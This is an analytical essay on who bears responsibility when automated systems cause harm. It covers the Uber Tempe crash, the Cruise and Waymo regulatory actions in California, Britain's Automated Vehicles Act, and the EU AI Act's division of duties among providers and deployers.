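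This undermines the common practice of estimating risk by multiplying the software's failure rate by the driver's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and an alert driver misses one in 100. Multiplying the two gives one uncaught hazard in 100,000. But if the driver looks away 34% of the time, as Vasquez did, and misses whatever happens then, at least one hazard in about 3,000 gets past both, more than 30 times as many.

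Vasquez also had little information about how the software was performing. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing indicated that the software was switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object". Although she could brake at any time, even an attentive driver would have had to infer from the car's behaviour that the software had made a mistake. The job therefore met only half of Leveson's test for a controller.

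Complacency only partly explains the operator's distraction. The NTSB called one 26.5-second look at the console deliberate distraction, but it also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. She chose to stream a show, which broke a clear rule, but a company that employs hundreds of people to watch a mostly reliable machine should expect some of them to stop paying attention.

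When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's automatic braking system active, after changing the frequency of its own radars, and limited the cars to 25 mph.

### The cause and the recommendations

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of adequate measures against complacency, all resulting from a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

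Its six recommendations went to four addressees:

- **NHTSA** should require a safety report from every company that tests on public roads, and should evaluate whether the safeguards are adequate, including the monitoring of drivers.
- **Arizona** should require an application that explains how the company will manage crashes and inattentive drivers, and should have experts review it before granting a permit.
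- **The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators**, which represents state and local officials, should encourage other states to do the same.
- **Uber** should finish building a safety management system, with written policies, risk assessment, continual checks on whether its measures work, and staff training.

Vasquez is listed first among the causes, but no recommendation was simply to tell drivers to pay attention. That makes sense for an agency whose job is to prevent the next crash and which by law does not assign blame. Another driver would face the same temptation, but a permit review or a working emergency brake would protect people regardless of who was driving.

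### How the criminal cases ended

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The letter did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. Her lawyers said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played, Fox News reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent.

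Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court. Ryan and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity, because no court examined whether the company was liable for a test programme with so few safeguards.

The only person convicted of a crime was therefore the last one in the chain, in the position that Porter and colleagues call a liability sink. Vasquez was a less sympathetic example than their clinician, who may have done nothing wrong, because she broke a rule that she understood and could easily have followed. But people are bad at staying alert for hours beside a machine that seldom needs help, and Uber chose to give that task to one person. It is fair to blame her for watching the show, but much less fair to treat her as the only one at fault for the death.

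### Mapping responsibility for the crash

Ryan and colleagues tried out their method for mapping responsibility on this crash. Its basic unit is a statement of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, marked with an asterisk if it belongs to an AI system. Arrows connect actors to occurrences and to resources, such as a collision warning that one actor produces and another uses. Other arrows show who is subordinate to whom.

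Each arrow from an actor to an occurrence is labelled with a type of responsibility: role, causal, moral or legal. The method divides moral responsibility into attributability (the actor did something voluntarily) and accountability (the actor faces praise or blame for it).

Analysts draw the diagram twice. The first version shows the planned tasks. Uber assesses risks and monitors its driver, the software warns of collisions, and the driver watches and intervenes. The analysts then apply prompts such as "missing", "late", "insufficient", "overloaded" and "misassigned" to each task. In the second version, "warning of collision" becomes "(late) warning of collision", and the software's link to it changes from a task to a cause. The software is labelled only as a cause because it can have no moral or legal responsibility. The driver, Vasquez, is morally accountable for intervening late, and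 the diagram also shows her criminal liability for endangerment.

The second diagram shows more clearly how the burden on Vasquez grew. Uber's weak risk analysis led to a weaker driving system, which gave a late warning and left her with more to catch in less time. An accompanying table lists four failures by Uber: no driver monitoring, limited risk analysis, a disabled brake and poor safety culture. It classifies all four as causes of the crash, identifies no legal duty that Uber breached, and lists Uber's liability for each as "not tested".

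The diagram cannot show who made each decision at Uber because public documents do not name them, so it treats the company as a single institution. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The table also assigns the disabled brake to Uber alone, although Volvo had made it possible for Uber's design to switch it off.

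Ryan and colleagues are also too generous to Uber about its weak risk analysis. They treat it as only a cause of the crash, because staff were under pressure to deliver and so may not have acted voluntarily. That might excuse an engineer, but it is a poor excuse for the engineer's employer. The group's later white paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues), handles this better by asking who is answerable, meaning whom others can fairly ask to justify what happened. On this approach, Uber is answerable as an institution, and individual employees could cite the pressure in their defence.

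Ryan and colleagues also applied the method to a system they are developing to predict complications of type 2 diabetes, for which they knew of no accident to work back from. The prompts led them to add tasks, such as checking the quality of the training data. But many of the proposed remedies relied on the clinician's judgement, which could leave the clinician with more work and more of the risk.

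### Is this only hindsight?

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew how the Tempe drive ended. A fairer test would use only what the parties knew before 18 March 2018.

Uber knew that drivers were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its video checks caught 18 drivers doing so, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, because Uber rarely looked at the video unless somebody had reported a problem. During the same period, it removed the second person from its cars and merged the two jobs into one. The prompt "overloaded" would have applied from then on.

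Uber also knew about jaywalkers. Its drivers met them routinely and trained with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. Uber had deliberately chosen the disabled brake and the one-second pause, so it knew about both without an investigation. The risk of inattention was public knowledge too. In 2017, after the 2016 Tesla crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers with driver-assistance systems find better ways to detect when a driver stops paying attention. Arizona could have looked to California, which had required permits for testing since 2014.

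A diagram of roles would not have revealed that the software repeatedly lost Herzberg's tracking history. It could only have shown that somebody needed to test how the software handled pedestrians. Engineers might have found the flaw by testing the software with a person pushing a bicycle.

Uber's record was weak evidence of how safe its system was with one person in each car, because for most of the period it covered there were two. The German mammography figures had the same limitation. Uber's record may also have looked reassuring. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the software driving, another vehicle hit Uber's car.

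Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that only its exact time and place were unpredictable. This slightly overstates how predictable it was. Before the crash, a careful reviewer could have predicted that an inattentive driver would eventually encounter a pedestrian whom the software mishandled. But the reviewer would also have listed Uber's lack of a fatigue policy and its patchy drug testing as risks, and the NTSB found that neither fatigue nor impairment of the driver played a part. Uber could not have known which gap would matter first, but it could have put a second person back in the car, without any new technology, while it worked on the other gaps.

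## Driverless cars: permission granted in stages

When investigators urged Arizona to introduce permits after the Tempe crash, California already had them. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now issues three permits in sequence. A company must test its cars first with an employee in the driver's seat, and then with the seat empty, before it may run them as a business.

California places almost every duty on the "manufacturer", the company that makes or installs the driving system. For robotaxis, the manufacturer is usually also the operator. Waymo, for example, develops its own driving software and runs the taxi service that uses it.

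### What a company must show for each permit

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the two testing permits, and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial use. For an ordinary driverless car, the main steps are these:

| | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier testing | Trials under controlled conditions that imitate the operating domain | 50,000 miles on public roads with a test driver | 50,000 miles on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat |
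| Who helps when the software cannot cope | The test driver | Remote staff | Remote staff |
| Passengers | Free rides only | Free rides only | Paying passengers, if a second state agency agrees |
| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | No expiry date |

At every step the company must also describe its safety case, which has to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The description covers 14 topics, including cybersecurity, maintenance and how the company handled earlier incidents. The DMV may see only this description and not the evidence behind it, but it can ask for more and consult outside experts.

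Test drivers need a good driving record and training that suits their experience and the technical maturity of the system. They must watch the road and be able to take over immediately. The rules for test drivers do not require a second person in the car or a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention, so a company could still rely on a single driver who may become bored, as Uber did.

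To deploy its cars, the company defines their operating domain, which includes the types of road, weather and hours, and certifies that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. It must apply again before it operates the cars in a new area or on a new type of road, adds a new model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. It then needs another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

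This is almost the reverse of Lavin and colleagues' readiness levels, which require a new review when a component changes but not necessarily when the system moves. California's list of changes that need an application does not include a new version of the driving software. One practical reason is that a long review of every update would also delay safety fixes. As a result, the software on the road may differ a good deal from the software on which the permit was based.

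### Reports, suspensions and the 2026 revision

Once the cars are in service, the company reports every quarter how far they drove and how often one got stuck in a traffic lane until a person moved it. It sends the DMV the same crash reports it sends to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and reports safety defects to both on the same day. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it a priority.

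The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts a deployment permit. It can act at once if a company misrepresents safety information, if the driving system is under an open federal recall, or if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". An imminent hazard is a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone could finish investigating. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force while it waits.

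The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether a robotaxi company may carry paying passengers. When Waymo expanded its operating domain and added a new vehicle, the Ojai, it needed approval from both the DMV and the CPUC. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) accepted Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in August, after the DMV had approved the vehicle. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the DMV's latest revision did not change the CPUC's requirements.

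That revision took effect in stages from 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it brought in the mileage minimums, the safety case and standards for remote staff. Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a request. The DMV also gained explicit power to limit a fleet's size, its speed, or the roads and weather it may drive in, without suspending the whole permit. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a further rule that penalises companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

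The revision also opened the state to driverless heavy trucks, which need 500,000 test miles at each stage. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, have sued to have the truck rules repealed. They argue that the DMV did not properly study the consequences before letting 80,000-pound vehicles drive themselves.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Cruise then had every permit it needed. About a week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

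On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were in view of one of the car's cameras. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. California still asks companies to explain how a failing car will move out of traffic where practicable. In this case, pulling over caused a worse hazard than the one it was meant to prevent, because the software had misidentified the type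 of crash.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Nobody mentioned it to the DMV. Cruise said it had played the full video, but the DMV said the video had ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the second movement from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that the company had an adversarial attitude towards regulators. This account is fairly kind to Cruise, which was paying the firm. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

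The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that its cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with drivers, so in effect it went back to the first step. Two days later it stopped driverless operations across the country, and it then recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a crash. Its chief executive resigned in November.

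Cruise's fines were small: $112,500 to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under its agreement with prosecutors. Losing its permits hurt the company much more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, although it also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

The permit system had mixed results in this case. No stage of testing had caught the flaw, which is unsurprising because few test programmes would include a pedestrian trapped under the car. The suspension came three weeks after the crash and depended on another agency having seen the whole video. The DMV already had the power to suspend a company for misleading it, but had no reliable way to find out that it had been misled.

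The 2026 rules help with this. The DMV can now demand sensor data and camera footage, with a short deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. The safety case must describe how the company responds after a crash. This requirement might prompt an engineer to consider what the car should do if someone is underneath it, but a plan to pull over would also have looked reasonable to a reviewer.

### What 50,000 miles can prove

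Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *r* needs that probability to be only 5%, so that a more dangerous fleet would have been unlikely to get through without a death. Solving for *n* gives:

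n = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

One death during those miles raises the requirement to about 435 million.

By comparison, 50,000 miles is very little. A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 95% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. By the same formula, 50,000 faultless miles show only that a given kind of failure happens less than about once in 16,700 miles. A test of that length can reveal common mistakes, such as stopping for no reason, but it can't provide a useful estimate of the risk of death.

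No company could drive the full 275 million miles in testing. All companies together drove just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to a California Assembly paper. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 30 years. A commercial fleet of 4,500 cars could cover the distance in about 15 months if each car drove 50,000 miles a year, which is a guess but plausible for taxis.

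So the strongest evidence about deaths can only come after the public is using the cars. Stages limit the harm if the early evidence was wrong. If the software were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would be expected to kill 0.005 people over 50,000 miles and about 25 over a year of driving by that commercial fleet.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. If human drivers have about three injury crashes per million miles, a fleet needs only about a million miles without one to show, with the same confidence, that it beats that rate. This helps only if a system that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths. That seems likely, but a car could reliably avoid minor collisions in city traffic and still have a rare, lethal fault on freeways.

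The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but a fleet that has driven 275 million miles will have driven some of them on software it no longer uses.

### How safe the largest fleet has been

Waymo has by far the largest record of driverless driving in the United States. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company cites 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles.

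*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), sets out the method behind such figures. It compares Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human drivers in the same areas. The researchers took the human figures from police crash records, gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most, and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

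Reporting errors could shift these numbers but are unlikely to explain differences this large. The estimate for serious injuries is much less precise than the estimate for all injuries, because few crashes caused serious injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders can check part of their work because companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, which publishes much of the data.

The choice of comparison group matters more. The human figures include drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with worn brakes. That is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis would make a city safer than its present traffic does, but it does not show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a modern car. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re came closer to answering that. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries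 than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

The figures provide little evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary cars, one of them an empty Waymo. Waymo was plainly not to blame, but the human death rate also includes people killed through somebody else's fault, so leaving out such crashes would bias the comparison in Waymo's favour.

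Kusano and colleagues also studied only surface streets. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in late 2025, so its freeway record was very short compared with its long record on surface streets.

### A recall that did not fix the problem

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. Within days, Waymo stopped its freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 cars, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. Waymo had found more than a dozen such incidents, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs.

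Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying that the November incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and no collision took place on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Days later it filed two more federal recalls, one concerning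 closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that fail to stay stopped when police use hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars.

Waymo's statement and the DMV's order are compatible. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash figures, so Waymo could have an excellent safety record and still have a dangerous fault. The regulator needs reports of near misses as well as crashes. Highway crews and police officers are well placed to supply near-miss reports, and in this case a video on social media helped.

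The case also shows a weakness in recalls. Under American law, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and proposes the remedy for a defect. NHTSA can investigate and demand more, but it does not normally test a software fix before the cars return to the road. Here, the June fix was revealed to be inadequate only by new incursions.

The DMV responded more precisely than it could in the Cruise case. Waymo has gone back to the first step on freeways, where it tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, but it still carries passengers on California's surface streets. The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its corrections work, but it has not published the number of miles or the maximum error rate that would show this. A clear test would be useful, because Waymo presumably believed in June that it had solved the problem.

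### Britain's three-way division

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides among three parties what California mostly assigns to one:

- The **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the carmaker or software developer, answers for how the car drives itself. It must have the money and competence to do so, and must keep the car up to the legal standard for as long as the authorisation lasts.
- The **licensed operator** is responsible for journeys in which nobody in the car is in charge of it. Its work includes watching over the cars and dealing with breakdowns and other trouble.
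- The **user-in-charge** sits where a driver would and must take over when the car asks, after a reasonable warning. While the car drives itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance.

The division of responsibility matters most when the developer and operator are separate companies. If a carmaker sold driverless taxis to a local firm, the carmaker would be responsible for a car that ran a red light, and the firm for leaving a stranded car unattended. A company like Waymo would probably hold both roles, so the Act would do little to provide the independent customer that Uber lacked.

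The protection for the user-in-charge directly addresses the liability sink problem. A person who has been told the car is driving should not have to catch its mistakes. Handovers will be the difficult moments, because someone who has been reading for an hour may need longer than the warning allows to understand what is happening on the road.

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if somebody is killed or seriously injured as a result. The offence addresses conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does.

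Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the average-driver benchmark in Waymo's comparisons, and probably harder to measure, because police records do not identify which drivers were careful. The government has to set a test for this standard in a statement of safety principles.

Most of this is not yet in operation. As of June 2025, the government planned to open a permit scheme for small driverless taxi and bus services in spring 2026 and to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, a driverless passenger service can run only under the permit scheme in December 2026, and the duties and protections of the three parties are not yet in force. Companies may test on public roads with a safety driver under ordinary traffic law. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already makes insurers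 pay the victims of a car that was driving itself, but only if the government has listed the model as capable of doing so.

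## The EU's AI Act: one division of duties for many sectors

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies one division of duties to fields as different as medical devices, lifts, electricity supply and hiring, whereas California's and Britain's driverless-car rules were written for a single kind of machine. The Act calls the developer a provider and the operator a deployer, and most of its requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

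Suppose a manufacturer sells a forklift with cameras and a neural network that detects people in its path and applies the brakes, and a warehouse company buys it. Under the original Act, the manufacturer would be the provider and the warehouse company the deployer. In July 2026, before any of the Act's duties for high-risk systems had begun, lawmakers moved machinery from the Act's main regime to a separate regulation. The original division of duties still matters for the forklift because the European Commission, the EU's executive, has to copy much of it into machinery law.

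### What the manufacturer and the warehouse each have to do

The AI Act can class a system as high-risk in two ways. A system qualifies if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and the safety of the electricity supply. The grid fault detector would probably qualify this way. A system also qualifies if it is a product already covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

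| | Manufacturer (provider) | Warehouse (deployer) | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Manage risks; train and test on suitable data; build in logging and human oversight; write instructions; pass a conformity assessment | No duties yet | A notified body, if the product law calls for one |
| At first use | Supply the instructions, with accuracy figures and known limits | Tell workers and their representatives; assign competent people to oversee the system | Market surveillance authority |
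| In use | Collect and analyse performance data; correct or recall faulty systems; report serious incidents | Follow the instructions; monitor; keep logs for at least six months; stop using a system that seems dangerous and report it | Market surveillance authority |

The manufacturer must look for ordinary faults and for foreseeable misuse, such as drivers taping over a camera that makes the forklift brake too often. The Act ranks remedies much as the ISO/IEC guide does, with design changes first. The training and test data must represent the people and places where the forklift will be used, including cold stores where lenses fog up and workers crouching behind pallets. The manufacturer must also set its test limits in advance.

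A conformity assessment is the process of showing that the system meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, developers assess their own systems. For products, the assessment follows the product's own safety law, which may require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. After the sale, public inspectors called market surveillance authorities can demand documents, test products and order a recall. A company that breaks the main provider or deployer duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

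The Act splits human oversight between the manufacturer and the warehouse. The manufacturer has to design the system so that a person can understand its limits and stop it. The warehouse has to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A shift supervisor, for example, needs the authority to take a truck out of service even when orders are running late. No driver can supervise a braking decision that takes a fraction of a second, so oversight here mostly means noticing a pattern of failures.

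The logs help only partly with that, because the forklift's software, like the grid detector, cannot record what it failed to detect. A better design would also save the camera footage whenever the driver brakes hard and the software has detected nobody, since it is likely to have missed a person in some of those cases. The Act requires logs that help to identify risks, but leaves such details to the manufacturer and to technical standards.

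### How a warehouse can take on the manufacturer's duties

The roles depend on what a company does, so an operator can become the provider, with all the duties in the table's first column. It happens in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. A warehouse group that sells the forklifts on under its own brand would qualify, although a contract can divide the work differently.
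- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Software that counts pallets for stock control might be harmless, but if managers use it to rank drivers, it becomes a tool for monitoring workers, which is on the list of sensitive uses.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider's original assessment did not foresee, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the detector on the warehouse's own footage could affect compliance, and using an indoor truck in a yard full of lorries could alter the intended purpose. Unlike Lavin and colleagues' readiness levels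 or California's permits, the definition covers changes to both the software and the operating domain.

It makes sense to give the duty to the party that made the change, because it knows what it changed, but it may know very little about the rest of the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore requires the original provider to give its successor enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. A provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker of the pallet counter could do that with a sentence in the manual, but the exception would be little use to the maker of a braking system that was high-risk from the start.

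Suppliers further up the chain have duties too. If the forklift company buys its person detector from a camera firm, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the forklift company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them, although many open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The 2026 amendments allow fines for suppliers and original providers that fail to cooperate. This gives a small forklift company some leverage over a large AI developer, which might otherwise refuse to explain how its model fails.

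### Testing among real workers

The Act doesn't cover development and laboratory testing, so the manufacturer can drive its prototype at dummies on a closed track without any of these duties. Testing among real workers is covered, and the Act provides two ways to do it before sale.

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer tests its system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. Outside a sandbox, a developer can test in real conditions for up to six months, and can extend the test once by another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw it. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test. Consent is a weak protection in a warehouse, where workers may not feel free to refuse a test their employer has arranged.

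The forklift now falls under special rules. Each country may decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in machinery, and must adopt a framework before it does. The manufacturer and the authority must agree on a test plan, which Arizona did not require of Uber. For other products, people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, but the framework for machinery need not include this condition. It would have ruled out many useful tests, because nobody can reverse a failure to brake. Without it, the speed limits and physical barriers in the test plan are more important. Sandboxes will be open to machinery only to the extent that machinery law has incorporated the AI requirements.

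### Later dates

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendments moved both dates:

| System | Example | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | Grid fault detector | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that stay under the Act's main regime | Medical device, lift | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Forklift | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |

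Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late. A standard turns a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests that engineers can run, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without standards, every manufacturer and notified body would have to guess what such phrases require. Many countries were also slow to appoint their authorities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested linking the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, but the final law uses fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, although the standards could be late again.

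According to the law firm Cooley, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a product model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, provided the design does not change significantly. This spares manufacturers from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the product safer. Whether the machinery rules will contain a similar exception has not been decided.

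### Is the forklift's braking system still high-risk?

The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not have a safety function. Under a separate test, any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its purpose.

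The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the second test with gas heating. Software that tunes a boiler's combustion to save fuel may be a safety component, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the family cold or raise their bills.

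The forklift's emergency braking should easily pass the first test, since it is meant to prevent collisions. A manufacturer might call it "driver assistance" and argue that, if it fails, the truck is no more dangerous than an ordinary forklift. A brochure that promises fewer accidents would undermine that argument, because sales material counts as evidence of intended purpose under the law, as the manual does.

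The requirement for outside assessment could exclude many more machines. In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade explains that machines count only if they appear on one of two lists in machinery law. One list contains products that always need outside assessment, and the other contains products that manufacturers may assess themselves if they follow a suitable official standard. The department expects relatively few machines to qualify at present. The trade union federation industriAll Europe complains that negotiations in 2023 cut the categories needing outside assessment from 25 to six.

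Ordinary forklifts are on neither list. The first list includes safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and the second includes protective devices that detect people. A detector sold separately would probably be covered. A manufacturer that builds the detector into its own truck, and freezes the model before sale so that it stops learning, could argue that neither entry applies. If that argument succeeded, none of the AI requirements would apply to the forklift, even though a neural network controls its emergency brake. The Commission could settle the question with brief guidance.

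### What the move to machinery law changes

Machinery is now in the part of the AI Act where most duties do not apply directly, which has covered cars, trains and aircraft from the start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will govern the forklift instead. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP. The Commission must add AI requirements to the regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, and in the meantime manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

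Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the trade unions' objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They imagine a similar forklift, whose software fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the transfer leaves machinery without AI-specific rules for up to two years, and that nobody knows how much of the Act's protection will remain. In *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), ETUC warns that AI systems could bypass minimum safeguards and leave workers "exposed and unprotected".

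Lawmakers defended the exemption for machinery by arguing that manufacturers faced two overlapping sets of rules and that one set written for machines would be simpler. The amending law also requires the Commission to keep protection "consistent" with the AI Act. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption and wanted similar relief for medical devices.

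The case for the delay is much better than the case for the transfer. The original Act already built the AI requirements into a product's existing assessment, so the forklift company would not have needed two separate ones. The 2026 law also created a power to lift duplicate duties for products that stay in the main regime, and lawmakers could have used it for machinery. During the negotiations, industriAll Europe's letter *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) asked what evidence showed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers, and whether anyone had assessed the effect on workers. The Commission's proposal answers neither question. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, but those figures don't cover the machinery transfer, which was not yet in the proposal. The Commission also provided no impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical.

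The unions overstate the immediate loss, however. The Act's duties for AI in machinery would not have begun until August 2027, so workers will wait at most one more year if the Commission meets its deadline, the same delay as for medical devices. And from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will itself require machines with self-evolving or autonomous behaviour to record data about their safety software's decisions and keep it for a year. That data could help explain the imaginary near miss, but the record is for the authorities, and neither law gives the driver or a safety representative a right to see it.

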